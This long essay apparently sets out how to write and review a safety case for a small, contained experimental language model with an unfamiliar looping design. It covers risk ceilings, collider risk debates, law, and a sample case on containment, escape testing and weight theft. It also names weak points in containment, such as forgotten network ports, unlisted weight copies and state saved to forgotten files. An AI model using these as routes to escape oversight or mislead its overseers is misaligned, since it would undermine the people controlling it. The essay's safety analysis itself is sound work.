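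Feakins and colleagues discuss a different complaint from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases makes people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. According to thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and argued that companies need to change their culture as well as their rules. If he is right, a company that doesn't want to hear bad news will treat any required document as a formality.

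Barrett and colleagues answer Leveson by adopting her remedy. They reviewed DeepMind's case by trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and this change of aim led to much of what they found. Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is criticising a bad version of the method, because a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. A further reply, which neither group quite makes, is that the reviewers could attack DeepMind's assumption about human oversight because DeepMind had written it down. A company that tests a model, publishes the scores and relies on the same assumption without stating it would not have received that criticism.

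That reply works only if somebody reads the document looking for faults. The Nimrod's adviser also had the document, and that was not enough. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" to draw attention to what could go wrong, and Clymer and colleagues suggested that AI reviewers read both. Feakins and colleagues disagree, noting that the defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. But the counter-cases against DeepMind, written by specialists in the same field, serve much the same purpose as risk cases, so the ministry's decision seems a poor reason to avoid writing down the opposing argument.

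The objection about separate phases largely does not apply to the example prototype. Its whole lifecycle, from the first drawing to the deletion of its weights, fits into one small project that a single safety case can cover.

### Reviewing a secret design

Few people can review even an ordinary frontier model well, and nobody outside the developer has run the looping design. The developer also wants to keep the design secret, since a successful architecture could be worth a great deal. Reuters reported in October that disputes over trade secrets had been a main obstacle in talks between evaluators and the large companies. Model architecture is off limits even to METR's team inside Anthropic, though Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, notes that the company may share it in some circumstances. That restriction is tolerable when a reviewer is mainly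 assessing how a model behaves and how well the company monitors it, but the prototype needs review because of its architecture.

Somebody who knows nothing about the loop can still check many of the prototype's safeguards. An electrician can look for network hardware and test the power timer. An inspector can roughly bound the number of training operations. If the room contains eight chips that can each perform at most 10^15 operations a second, then they cannot perform more than about 2.5 × 10^22 operations in 36 days. This is two and a half times the promised limit, but the argument from size was meant to hold even after a hundredfold surprise, so the inspector doesn't need a better figure. The inspector needs to be there from the start, because otherwise the developer could bring in a model trained somewhere else.

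Other claims depend on the code, and someone has to confirm how many operations each pass performs, whether anything survives from one run to the next, and whether the developer tuned the ordinary comparison model as carefully as the looping one. An on-site review on the terms of OpenAI's pilot would suit this well. Two reviewers could read the code on a computer in the developer's office and leave with only their notes, which the developer could check for design details but not for opinions. They would also record a checksum, a short number computed from the code that changes if anyone edits the code, so that an inspector could later confirm that the server was running the same program. The main weakness is that reviewers who have never seen such a design may overlook what an experienced person would find suspicious. Researchers who have worked on other recurrent models would be the best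 candidates, but they are also the most likely to work for a competitor one day.

Summary measures, such as the opaque serial depth that Redwood Research wants companies to report, reveal less about the design, but they are easy to provide and let a much wider audience raise objections. However, a summary covers only the dangers that somebody thought to measure, and an unfamiliar design may have others. For example, a correct depth figure would not show that the program saves its state to a forgotten file.

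A paid opposing team would address that problem more directly. The team would write the strongest counter-case it could, with the same access as the on-site reviewers, and the developer would have to answer each point in writing. A bonus for every defeater would produce a long list of trivial ones, while a team that hoped the developer would hire it again might be too lenient. A fixed fee, paid in advance through a funder that also chooses the team, would avoid both problems. The team would still be guessing about a design that only the developer has run, so it should have time to work with the small puzzle models before it writes anything.

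On-site reading is the most important of these for the prototype, because a summary figure or a counter-case is of little use unless someone outside has seen the code. The workload is manageable. The DeepMind review took about four person-months, but much of that went into reconstructing information that a cooperative developer could have supplied. Six people working full time could do the same amount of work in less than three weeks. At one day a week, they would finish at about the time the developer was due to delete the weights.

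None of this gives the reviewers power to stop the experiment, but the divided decryption key could. If an outside reviewer holds one part, nobody can open the stored weights at the start of a new stage until the reviewer has seen the evidence and agreed. The key can't interrupt a run once the weights are loaded, so the timer has to do that. The key also fails as a safeguard if a staff member keeps an unencrypted copy of the weights, so the inspector would have to look for one.

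## How much remaining risk is acceptable, and who decides

Some risk remains even after reviewers have looked for flaws in a safety case and the developer has fixed the ones they found. Safety engineers call this residual risk. Somebody has to decide whether it is small enough. They can't decide by measurement alone, because they also have to consider how valuable the experiment is and who would be hurt if it went wrong.

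### Ceilings, reasonable effort and benefit

The simplest test is a fixed ceiling on risk. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators set a ceiling for each type of AI risk and require developers to show they are below it. Its illustrative ceilings are 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. For comparison, American reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The reactor figure is a yearly rate, but the AI figures aren't stated per year, per experiment or per anything else. If 1 in 100,000 were the limit for a single experiment, a thousand laboratories each running one experiment a year could together cause an average of one disaster a century without any of them exceeding it.

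British safety law also requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, a test usually known as "as low as reasonably practicable". *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes a similar British rule for nuclear waste sites. The yearly risk of serious harm to the people most exposed had to be below 1 in 100,000, and the operator had to keep looking for improvements until it was below 1 in a million.

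Suppose a serious accident with the example prototype would do $100 million of damage and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, which is an average loss of $10,000. A safeguard that halves the chance saves $5,000 on average. If "grossly more" means ten times as much, the developer has to buy the safeguard at any price up to $50,000. A power timer costs far less than that, so the developer has to include one. But for a new design the chance might be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, which would put the price limit anywhere from $5 million down to $500. Engineers in older industries often avoid such calculations by following established good practice, which doesn't yet exist for looping models.

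The remaining test compares the risk with the value of what people learn. That knowledge has value for safety only if it changes somebody's decision. If a developer will build a larger looping model however the prototype behaves, they learn how to build it better but can't count the experiment as a safety measure. Kent adds that a benefit can justify a risk without making it negligible, so a developer who relies on the benefit should admit that the risk needs justifying.

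An experiment can pass one test and fail another. With a risk of 1 in a million, the prototype would be well under the ceiling, but it would fail the effort test if the developer had not locked the room, and the benefit test if another laboratory had already published the answer.

### Risks to people nobody has asked

The five staff who use the prototype know it is untested, can ask questions, are paid, and can resign. If a thief used the weights to attack a hospital's computers, the patients would have had none of these advantages and probably would never have heard of the laboratory. The staff's consent therefore covers only harm to themselves. Britain's Health and Safety Executive similarly accepts more risk for workers than for the public, treating a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the most a worker should normally face and 1 in 10,000 as the most for a member of the public.

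A developer can't ask everyone who might be affected, so a body that answers to those people has to decide for them. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a programme at the British research agency ARIA, lists how to do this as an open problem. The programme is looking for ways for the affected groups to deliberate about acceptable risk, and for fair ways to combine their preferences when they disagree.

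The usual practice in science has been much less formal. Kent objects that the acceptable risk of catastrophe depends on the personal standards of whichever scientists a laboratory chooses to consult. These scientists may be excellent physicists or machine learning researchers without knowing much about risk or sharing the public's attitude to it.

### When the safety argument is itself wrong

A ceiling on risk is useful only if the developer compares the right number with it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a report's estimate of a risk holds only if the report's argument is sound. The report gives P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe (X) assuming the argument is sound (A), while the people at risk care about P(X), the probability of the catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound.

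A catastrophe can happen in two ways: the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway, or the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. Since both can't be true at once, their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A)

The probability of two things both being true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. So

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

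Suppose the report calculates a risk of 1 in a billion, the chance that its argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000, and the risk if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 0.000001001

The total risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. In a billion such experiments, about a thousand catastrophes would come from the million with flawed arguments, and about one from the 999 million with sound arguments. Another month spent looking for mistakes might therefore reduce the total more than improving the calculated risk from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion, which would make almost no difference.

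A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know a mistake can kill.

Ord and colleagues separate an argument's background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations, to find out where the argument might fail. For the prototype, the theory might be that ability depends predictably on training compute. The model would include the assumed efficiency of looping and the list of routes to harm, and the calculation would be the count of operations. An inspector can check the count in an afternoon. The theory and the model are much more likely to be wrong, because they come from designs that don't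 loop.

If an estimate of 1 in a billion is wrong, the true risk is probably higher, because almost every other possible value is higher. An estimate of 50% could just as easily be too high as too low. One objection to the formula is that it forbids everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that when there is no plausible way for dropping the pencil to cause a disaster, not dropping it is just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a bigger possible disaster deserves attention at a lower probability, and adds that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. But most of those claims are about systems much more powerful than the prototype, so they don't show that the prototype's risk is large.

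The developer can also use the formula to work out how reliable the barriers must be. Suppose the ceiling is 1 in 100,000 for the whole experiment and there is a 1 in 20 chance that the inability argument is wrong. If it is wrong, the chance of serious harm must be no more than 1 in 5,000. Barriers that fail 1 time in 100, with serious harm following 1 failure in 50, would just meet this limit. But the inability argument would most likely be wrong because the prototype was more capable than expected, which also makes the barriers more likely to fail. If they failed 1 time in 10, the risk would be ten times the ceiling.

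### Colliders and the end of the world

Physicists have had to argue in public that an experiment would not destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, smashes heavy atomic nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Before it started, some people feared it might produce a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until nothing else was left. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger, using both theoretical arguments against strangelets and evidence from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions in space for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

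A group at CERN, the European laboratory, put the risk over RHIC's planned ten years at less than 2 in 100 million and called this bound safe. Kent multiplied it by the world's 6 billion people and got 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 bystanders, so the bound was not enough by itself. This multiplication follows from the ordinary assumption that a small chance of many deaths is at least as bad as the expected number of deaths happening for certain, though the panel's leader called it "absurd". The CERN group had also claimed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but if the true risk had been at their bound, the Earth would probably not have lasted that long.

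The waste-site rule leads to an even stricter limit. It treated a yearly risk above 1 in a million as too high when typically fewer than ten people were at risk. The world's population is about a billion times larger, so Kent reasons that the corresponding limit for destroying the Earth is about 1 in 10^15 a year, before counting any future generations.

Kent notes that the published figures were upper bounds and that the true risk could well be zero. The other review, commissioned by Brookhaven, relied mainly on theory and concluded that a disaster was firmly excluded. But its first version also described a bound of around 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Its writers withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them. As Kent understands it, the US government had authorised the collider based partly on the first version, and Brookhaven did not seek a new authorisation.

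The cosmic-ray argument is also an example of how the chance of error accumulates. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the CERN group's analysis. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis was meant to exclude. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Their corrected bound, less than 1 in a trillion a year, was lower than the original, so correcting the flaw did not reveal a greater risk, but nobody knew that when the collider started.

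CERN's Large Hadron Collider raised a similar fear about microscopic black holes. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN's 2003 safety report relied on the theory that such black holes would evaporate at once, while its 2008 report relied on evidence from cosmic rays. Since the conclusion stayed the same when the main argument for it changed, an outsider should ask whether the reviewers would have accepted any other conclusion.

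The later argument was better, though. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008), which the new report drew on, considered what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate and began to swallow the Earth. Any that could do so quickly would also have formed when cosmic rays hit white dwarfs, which are much denser than the Earth, and would have destroyed those stars long ago. This argument is needed only if the evaporation argument fails, and it uses different evidence. Ord and colleagues praise the layered approach but still think the reports were not enough to justify starting the LHC. If the limit was 1,000 expected deaths and the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster if it was wrong had to be below 0.15%. They saw no good grounds for choosing so low a number.

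Both colliders then ran for years without harm. This is little evidence that the reviews were right, since the same would almost certainly have happened if the risk had been a thousand times higher than the reviewers claimed.

Almost everyone who judged the risk from RHIC was a physicist with some interest in the answer. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at RHIC could have affected CERN, which was also planning heavy-ion collisions. Courts could judge such risks instead. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) repeats the central point of Ord and colleagues, that when a calculated risk is very low, the chance of a mistake in the calculation is usually higher. A judge can't redo the physics but can ask how such a mistake might have happened, who checked for it, and what the checkers stood to lose.

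The example prototype is much less dangerous than a black hole, so it doesn't need a risk limit as strict as 1 in 10^15. It also lacks the physicists' best evidence, which was billions of years of similar events in nature, because looping language models don't occur naturally.

### Waiting for a theory

Some people think no calculation of this kind can be good enough yet. Researchers in agent foundations try to work out mathematically what an agent is, how it comes to have goals, and how it would act in untested situations. The strictest conclusion from their concerns is that nobody should run an unfamiliar system until a theory can predict what it will do.

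In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Long, a doctoral student among the safety engineers at the University of York, argues that people who apply established safety methods to very capable AI immediately run into unsolved scientific problems that agent foundations researchers study. For instance, safety engineers start by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. If it is too narrow, they miss risks the developer is responsible for, and if it is too wide, the developer has to answer for things it can't control. The example prototype's server is easy to put inside the boundary, but the five people who read its output are harder to place. If they are outside, nobody has dealt with the risk that the prototype misleads them, but if they are inside, the developer has to vouch for what they do with an idea after they go home.

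Theory has made some progress. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, asks what any competent agent must contain, however it was built. A 2025 result applies to agents that can see everything relevant about their environment and always act the same way in the same situation. If such an agent does well enough on every goal in a sufficiently varied set of multi-step tasks, it must contain a usable model of how its actions change the world. Such a result suits an unfamiliar architecture because it doesn't depend on whether the design loops. But it assumes good performance, which the prototype's developer can't predict, and it doesn't show what the agent would do with its model. AISI hopes learning theory can eventually provide warning signs of when training will fail, which would be closer to what the developer needs.

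The best reply is that an approver needs a limit on the harm, not a prediction of behaviour. Fermi's group, for example, relied on measurements from small piles. A good theory doesn't guarantee safety either. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. This reply is convincing for a weak model in a locked room. It becomes less convincing as the model grows more capable, because the boundary between the system and the people around it then depends more on how the system behaves.

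### Waiting for a proof

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for the ARIA programme, makes a related demand for mathematical guarantees. It argues that ordinary tests are much better at finding problems than at ruling them out, because testers can try only a finite number of prompts and users will find others. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered an infinite range of starting conditions. A "gatekeeper" would contain a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a definition of harm. It would let an AI system act only with a machine-checked proof that the probability of harm stayed below an agreed limit.

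ARIA has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving so fast that a dedicated team no longer needed to develop the machine learning side. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In a version of the plan by Ammann, Ammann considers early international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and its main aim is no longer to produce the kind of guarantee that a developer of a new architecture might wait for.

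Dalrymple's plan mainly concerned AI used in settings such as power grids. Extending its standard to every experiment would stop the example prototype indefinitely, because nobody can write a complete mathematical definition of "does no serious harm" for a system that talks to people. Even a correct proof guarantees its conclusion only if its assumptions hold. In Ord and colleagues' terms, a proof checker nearly eliminates errors of calculation but doesn't catch a wrong theory or an incomplete model. Ammann similarly argues that as proofs become easier to produce, people's trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them.

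Proofs would still be useful for parts of the experiment. Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating the new tools was a firewall with a formal proof that it works. The prototype has no network to protect, but its developer could ask for a proof that the program around the model can only read text in and write text out, or that it overwrites the looping state after every run. These are precise claims about small pieces of ordinary software. It seems reasonable to demand proofs where they are this practical, but not to treat them as proof that the model is safe.

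### Learning by building

People who want to run small experiments often say that the theory and guarantees can't be developed without them. The history of the colliders offers some support for this. By the time of the *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), physicists had measured which particles RHIC's collisions produce. The results fitted simple models in which strangelets were very unlikely, which strengthened the case for the LHC. Kent, a strong critic of the reviews, also suggested cautious preliminary experiments to test the new physics before running RHIC in full.

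Developers can work out a model's opaque serial depth before training it, and they can learn a lot by training models with a few million parameters on puzzles. A developer who wants to train a model with a billion parameters should be able to name a question that experiments on smaller models can't answer. One such question might be whether the model's loop still behaves predictably after training on ordinary human text.

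Small experiments also tend to lead to larger ones. If the prototype behaves well, the developer will cite its record as a reason to continue, and if it behaves strangely, the developer will want a bigger model to find out why. Kent warns against assuming that every interesting experiment has to happen and using the risk analysis to justify it. A good safeguard is to write down beforehand which results would lead the developer to abandon the design. If no result would, the developer is building a product in stages rather than investigating whether the design is safe.

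The argument for building a prototype is strongest when other people are likely to use the design anyway. OpenAI already sells a model that reportedly loops, so knowing how looping affects monitoring would help people who have no say in whether companies use it. With a completely new design, the developer might be creating the danger the experiment is meant to investigate.

### When success is the hazard

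Suppose the experiment ends with no escape, no injuries, and the weights deleted on time. The prototype also reasons far better than an ordinary model of its size, and none of its thinking is in readable text. The five staff now know the design works. One of them joins a larger company, or the developer raises money by describing the result, and a year later somebody trains the same design with ten thousand times the compute.

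Containing a prototype can't stop the idea behind it from spreading. Even a partial leak may be enough. A company that learns only that looping without text works well has a good reason to put its own researchers on the problem, and they may work out the rest in a few months. The strong result a developer hopes for would therefore also do the most to spread the design. Daniel Kokotajlo's worry about Astra, that others might go further than OpenAI had, was about this kind of spread.

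Some people would conclude that nobody should build the prototype. How convincing this is depends on what would have happened without the experiment. Suppose larger companies would have adopted the design within five years anyway, and the experiment brings this forward by six months. The extra harm is then the harm caused by the design arriving six months earlier, minus the benefit of the early warning. If nobody else would have thought of the design for twenty years, the experiment may be responsible for nearly all the harm that follows. Researchers are poor judges of this, since people who have just had an original idea are unlikely to think that others are about to have it too.

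The best reply is that early knowledge gives people a chance to reject the design, which was one of Redwood Research's reasons for wanting companies to report on prototypes. Regulators can't restrict a design they have never heard of. But this works only if somebody acts on the warning. Evidence that an architecture is powerful and hard to monitor might lead to a rule against it or a race to adopt it, and at present a race seems more likely.

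Secrecy is another possible answer. The first version of ARIA's plan would have kept much of the machine learning research private by default, in a single organisation with strong security. The prototype's developer could publish what it learned about monitoring and withhold the details needed to reproduce the prototype, though secrecy makes outside review harder. It could also promise not to scale up or sell the design without a new review. Such promises are worth making, but a successful developer would have a strong financial reason to break them. The developer would have to make them before the first run, because it will be least tempted to scale up or sell the design before it knows whether the design works.

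This objection to the prototype is the hardest to answer because better engineering doesn't reduce the danger. The laboratory also can't be left to weigh this risk alone, because it would collect most of the profit from a successful design, while everyone else would share the consequences if larger versions turned out to be uncontrollable.

### What the law covers

A small prototype in a private laboratory falls outside nearly all of the new AI law. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. If the developer put the prototype on the market, its size would keep it out of the strictest category. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than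 10^25 operations, a thousand times the prototype's limit. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at all is generally 10^23 operations.

The Act's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they are complying, takes account of architecture. A company can do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, but only if it knows of no difference in architecture that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk. A company with a large looping model could therefore find it hard to rely on tests of an ordinary one. But the code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, so this rule would apply to a large successor to the prototype but not to the prototype itself.

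California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten thousand times the prototype's limit. Tam writes in *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new rules, that the law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. A threshold based on operations doesn't account for any gain in ability from a more efficient design, and such gains first appear in small prototypes.

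No comparable federal law exists in the United States. The accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main proposals as of December 4:

| Proposal | Main control | When it applies |
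|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A licence for advanced models | Before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Mainly around release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies and binding standards | Before internal or external deployment |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering experiments, because it includes internal deployment and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But it covers frontier models, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Kyler (2026), in *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world*, lists other bills, including one that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department sets up safeguards. A model with a billion parameters would probably not count as advanced under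 any of these bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but calls their scope and timing uncertain under a divided government.

Ordinary law applies to models of any size. If the prototype broke into another organisation's computers, the victim could sue and a prosecutor might investigate. The essay *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* favours this approach over regulation by experts because the law punishes harm and leaves developers free to work out how to avoid it. The threat of punishment should make a developer more careful, but it is less useful when the possible damage exceeds what the developer could pay. It would also be hard to apply to a laboratory whose idea caused harm only after another company had scaled it up.

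For now, the developer of the example prototype can usually decide alone. If it wants anything like public consent, it has to arrange this itself. Kent advised physicists to agree on the acceptable risk well before the experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment. The developer could do the same by publishing its risk ceiling before writing the safety case and letting an outside panel change the number. The panel should consider how the design could spread as well as the barriers around the machine. It would also need the power to refuse approval, which most outside reviewers of AI companies still lack.

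## A complete safety case for the example prototype

The safety case below is an illustration. Nobody has built the example prototype, so the case describes evidence a developer could collect, and its probabilities are guesses. AISI recommends detailed sketches even when they involve guesswork, because reviewers can find flaws more easily in a detailed argument than in a general one.

The form comes from the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. The developer starts with a top claim and works down to claims specific enough to test, using decomposition or substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to test, as when an engineer tests a sample of rope instead of the rope in the lift shaft. The developer must also support a side-claim each time, showing that the parts cover the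 whole claim after a decomposition, or that the two things are similar enough after a substitution.

### The top claim

The developer claims:

> Training the example prototype on one disconnected server in one locked room, running it there for up to twelve weeks and then deleting its weights has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever causing serious harm through the prototype's actions, its output or the theft of its weights.

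Serious harm here means a death or more than $10 million of damage. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* uses a threshold of more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties, or $1 billion of damage. That threshold suits a company whose products reach billions of people, but it would be too lenient for a prototype with one server and five staff, which could do a great deal of damage and still fall far below it.

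The stated constraints don't specify when the twelve weeks begin. In the claim, they begin when training ends, so the weights would exist for about 17 weeks if training took 36 days.

Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical ceilings on risk because nobody can yet measure the risks of frontier AI reliably enough to compare them with one. The same objection applies to the prototype, but a number is still useful for checking whether the parts of the argument are strong enough to support the whole, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a measurement.

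The claim doesn't cover harm from larger models that other people might build after hearing that the design works. Goemans and colleagues mark some claims in their template as out of scope, so that readers can see what a fuller case would still have to show. The prototype's case needs to do the same with the claim that knowledge of the design will not lead to serious harm, for which the developer has no good evidence.

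### Six sub-claims

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest defeater | What a reviewer checks in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability: the prototype is too weak to do serious harm | Anyone can already download models trained with 10^24 operations, the prototype's equivalent after a hundredfold gain in efficiency; small runs and later test scores stay within the forecast | The design has a strong ability that nobody knew how to bring out | Repeats a small comparison with the reviewer's own settings and chooses some of the test questions |
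| Limits: the developer keeps to the stated constraints | Training records, the number of chips, a checksum of the code | The training data includes text from a much stronger model | Counts the chips, attends from the first day and reads random samples of the data |
| Containment: nothing gets out except through the five staff | No network hardware; failed escape attempts by people and by a stronger public model | Somebody forgot a connection, such as a remote-management port | Opens the server, then tries to send a message out and watches for it at the other end |
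| Stopping: the stages end the experiment before serious harm | Dated predictions, low score ceilings, tests of the power timer | A dangerous ability appears suddenly between two checkpoints | Compares the predictions with the results and watches the timer cut the power |
| Weights: nobody steals them, and the developer deletes every copy | A divided key, a list of all copies, records of destroyed drives | One copy is missing from the list | Searches for unlisted copies and watches staff destroy the drives |
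| Findings: staff handle the output safely | Two people read all free text; nobody runs the prototype's programs | A researcher takes a useful program home | Sits in on a reading session and interviews staff separately |

The table includes a row about weights because, as Feakins and colleagues point out, a safety case should last until the system is scrapped. A real case would go several levels deeper than this table. Habli and colleagues note that engineers expect more detail when a system is more novel and uncertain, so a short argument is not justified just because the experiment is small.

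The developer also needs a side-claim that the six sub-claims cover every route to serious harm. Goemans and colleagues assume some of their own side-claims about completeness without evidence, and call uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. The prototype's developer can do slightly better by asking each reviewer for a list of routes before showing them its own. If the lists mostly agree, fewer routes are probably missing, though people from the same field may all overlook the same one.

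Much of the evidence in the table does not exist before training. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern for systems whose abilities people discover only by testing. The developer relies on controls such as isolation, explains and fixes the hazards that tests reveal, and states the remaining risk statistically. For the prototype, this means approving the case in parts. The limits and containment claims are enough to approve toy tasks. The full training run also requires results from the small runs, and free text requires scores from the contained tests.

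Lee and colleagues also allow developers of novel systems to start by analogy with systems that people already understand, but warn that analogies weaken as architectures diverge. The inability claim starts as such an analogy, between the prototype and ordinary models.

### The forecast that several sub-claims share

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance that all ten fail is still one in ten. Dung and Mai list extreme or sudden growth in capability among the conditions that could defeat several safety techniques at once.

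The prototype's safeguards have this problem, and writing out the side-claims makes it visible. For the inability claim, the developer uses public models as a guide to what the prototype could do. In the escape test, a public model tries to get out in the prototype's place. Both substitutions rely on the side-claim that the prototype is no more capable than an ordinary model trained with 10^24 operations. This is the developer's capability forecast, and the stopping and findings claims partly depend on it too.

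| Sub-claim | If the prototype is more able than forecast | Evidence available today |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Fails | Fair for average ability; no good evidence for its strongest abilities |
| Limits | Holds | Good, if the inspector attends from the start |
| Containment | The missing network still helps, but the sandbox may fail | Good for hardware, fair for software |
| Stopping | The timer still works, but the stages may be too large | Good for the timer; no good evidence that dangerous abilities appear gradually |
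| Weights | Holds, but a theft does more harm | Good for listed copies, weak for secret ones |
| Findings | The output may mislead its readers | No good evidence about how well readers would resist |

The limits and weights claims don't depend on the forecast, because the model's ability doesn't affect whether a count of chips is correct. But both claims, like the findings claim, assume that all five staff are honest. One dishonest person could add forbidden text to the training data, keep a copy of the weights and run the prototype's programs at home. The best protection against this is an inspector who is not one of the five.

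Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated how quickly doubt accumulates when every part of an argument has to be true. For 95% confidence in a fragment with seven parts, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part. One of their methods, from *Assurance 2.0* (2020), adds the doubts, so seven doubts of 0.7% make about 5%. The sum is an upper limit on the total doubt even if the individual doubts have a common cause.

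Serious harm requires more than one of the prototype's six sub-claims to be false. If the prototype is as weak as forecast, an escape or a theft does little damage. A stronger prototype could cause serious harm only if it escaped, or if somebody stole it or misused its output. If safety instead depended on all six sub-claims being true, a risk ceiling of 1 in 100,000 would allow an average doubt of only 1 in 600,000 for each, which nobody could justify.

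Suppose again that the forecast has a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong and that, if it is wrong, serious harm follows 1 failure in 50. To meet the ceiling, the chances of an escape, a theft and a mishandled finding can add up to no more than 1 in 100. They would probably add up to more for a prototype that beats the forecast, since it would be better at getting past a sandbox and misleading its readers. If the chances of an escape and a mishandled finding are 1 in 10 each and the chance of theft is 1 in 300, the risk of serious harm is about 20 in 100,000. If the small runs reveal nine out of ten bad forecasts before the full training run, the risk falls to about 2 in 100,000, which is still twice the ceiling. With that check in place, the three chances could add up to 1 in 10 and still meet the ceiling.

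That seems achievable for a machine with no network and no tools, but only if the escape test used attackers much more capable than the prototype is forecast to be. The developer should therefore use the strongest model it can download and fit on the server as the attacker, and put any spare effort into the small runs before it buys a second lock.

Someone has to decide whether to approve the experiment despite the gaps in the evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this person write a small case that they understand enough to decide, including a list of what they do not understand and whether it matters. For the prototype, the list would begin with the looping state. Not understanding it matters little to the argument based on the missing network, but a great deal to the inability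 claim.

Decision-makers would also have to identify the argument's simplifications and explain why they are true enough for the decision. One is effective compute, which reduces many uneven abilities to a single number. This simplification is probably true enough when the prototype is far below the leading models.

### Changing one thing at a time

Each of these changes breaks a stated constraint or a prediction, so the developer would need a new or revised case.

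| Change | Sub-claims that fail | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 training operations | Inability, limits, containment, stopping | Do not proceed; an intermediate model would need its own case |
| Internet access | Containment, weights, findings and part of limits | Do not connect; use stored web pages |
| Learning during runs | Limits and stopping, then inability if the learning lasts | Proceed only if staff erase the learning after each run |
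| Early tests far above the forecast | Inability, part of containment, findings | Stop; the full training run should not go ahead |

### The same design at 10^25 operations

With the same hundredfold allowance for efficiency, 10^25 operations would be equivalent to 10^27 in an ordinary model, twice the figure for Grok 4. The developer could no longer support the inability claim by pointing to what the public can already download. The software barriers and the score ceilings would fail as well, because the developer chose them using the old forecast.

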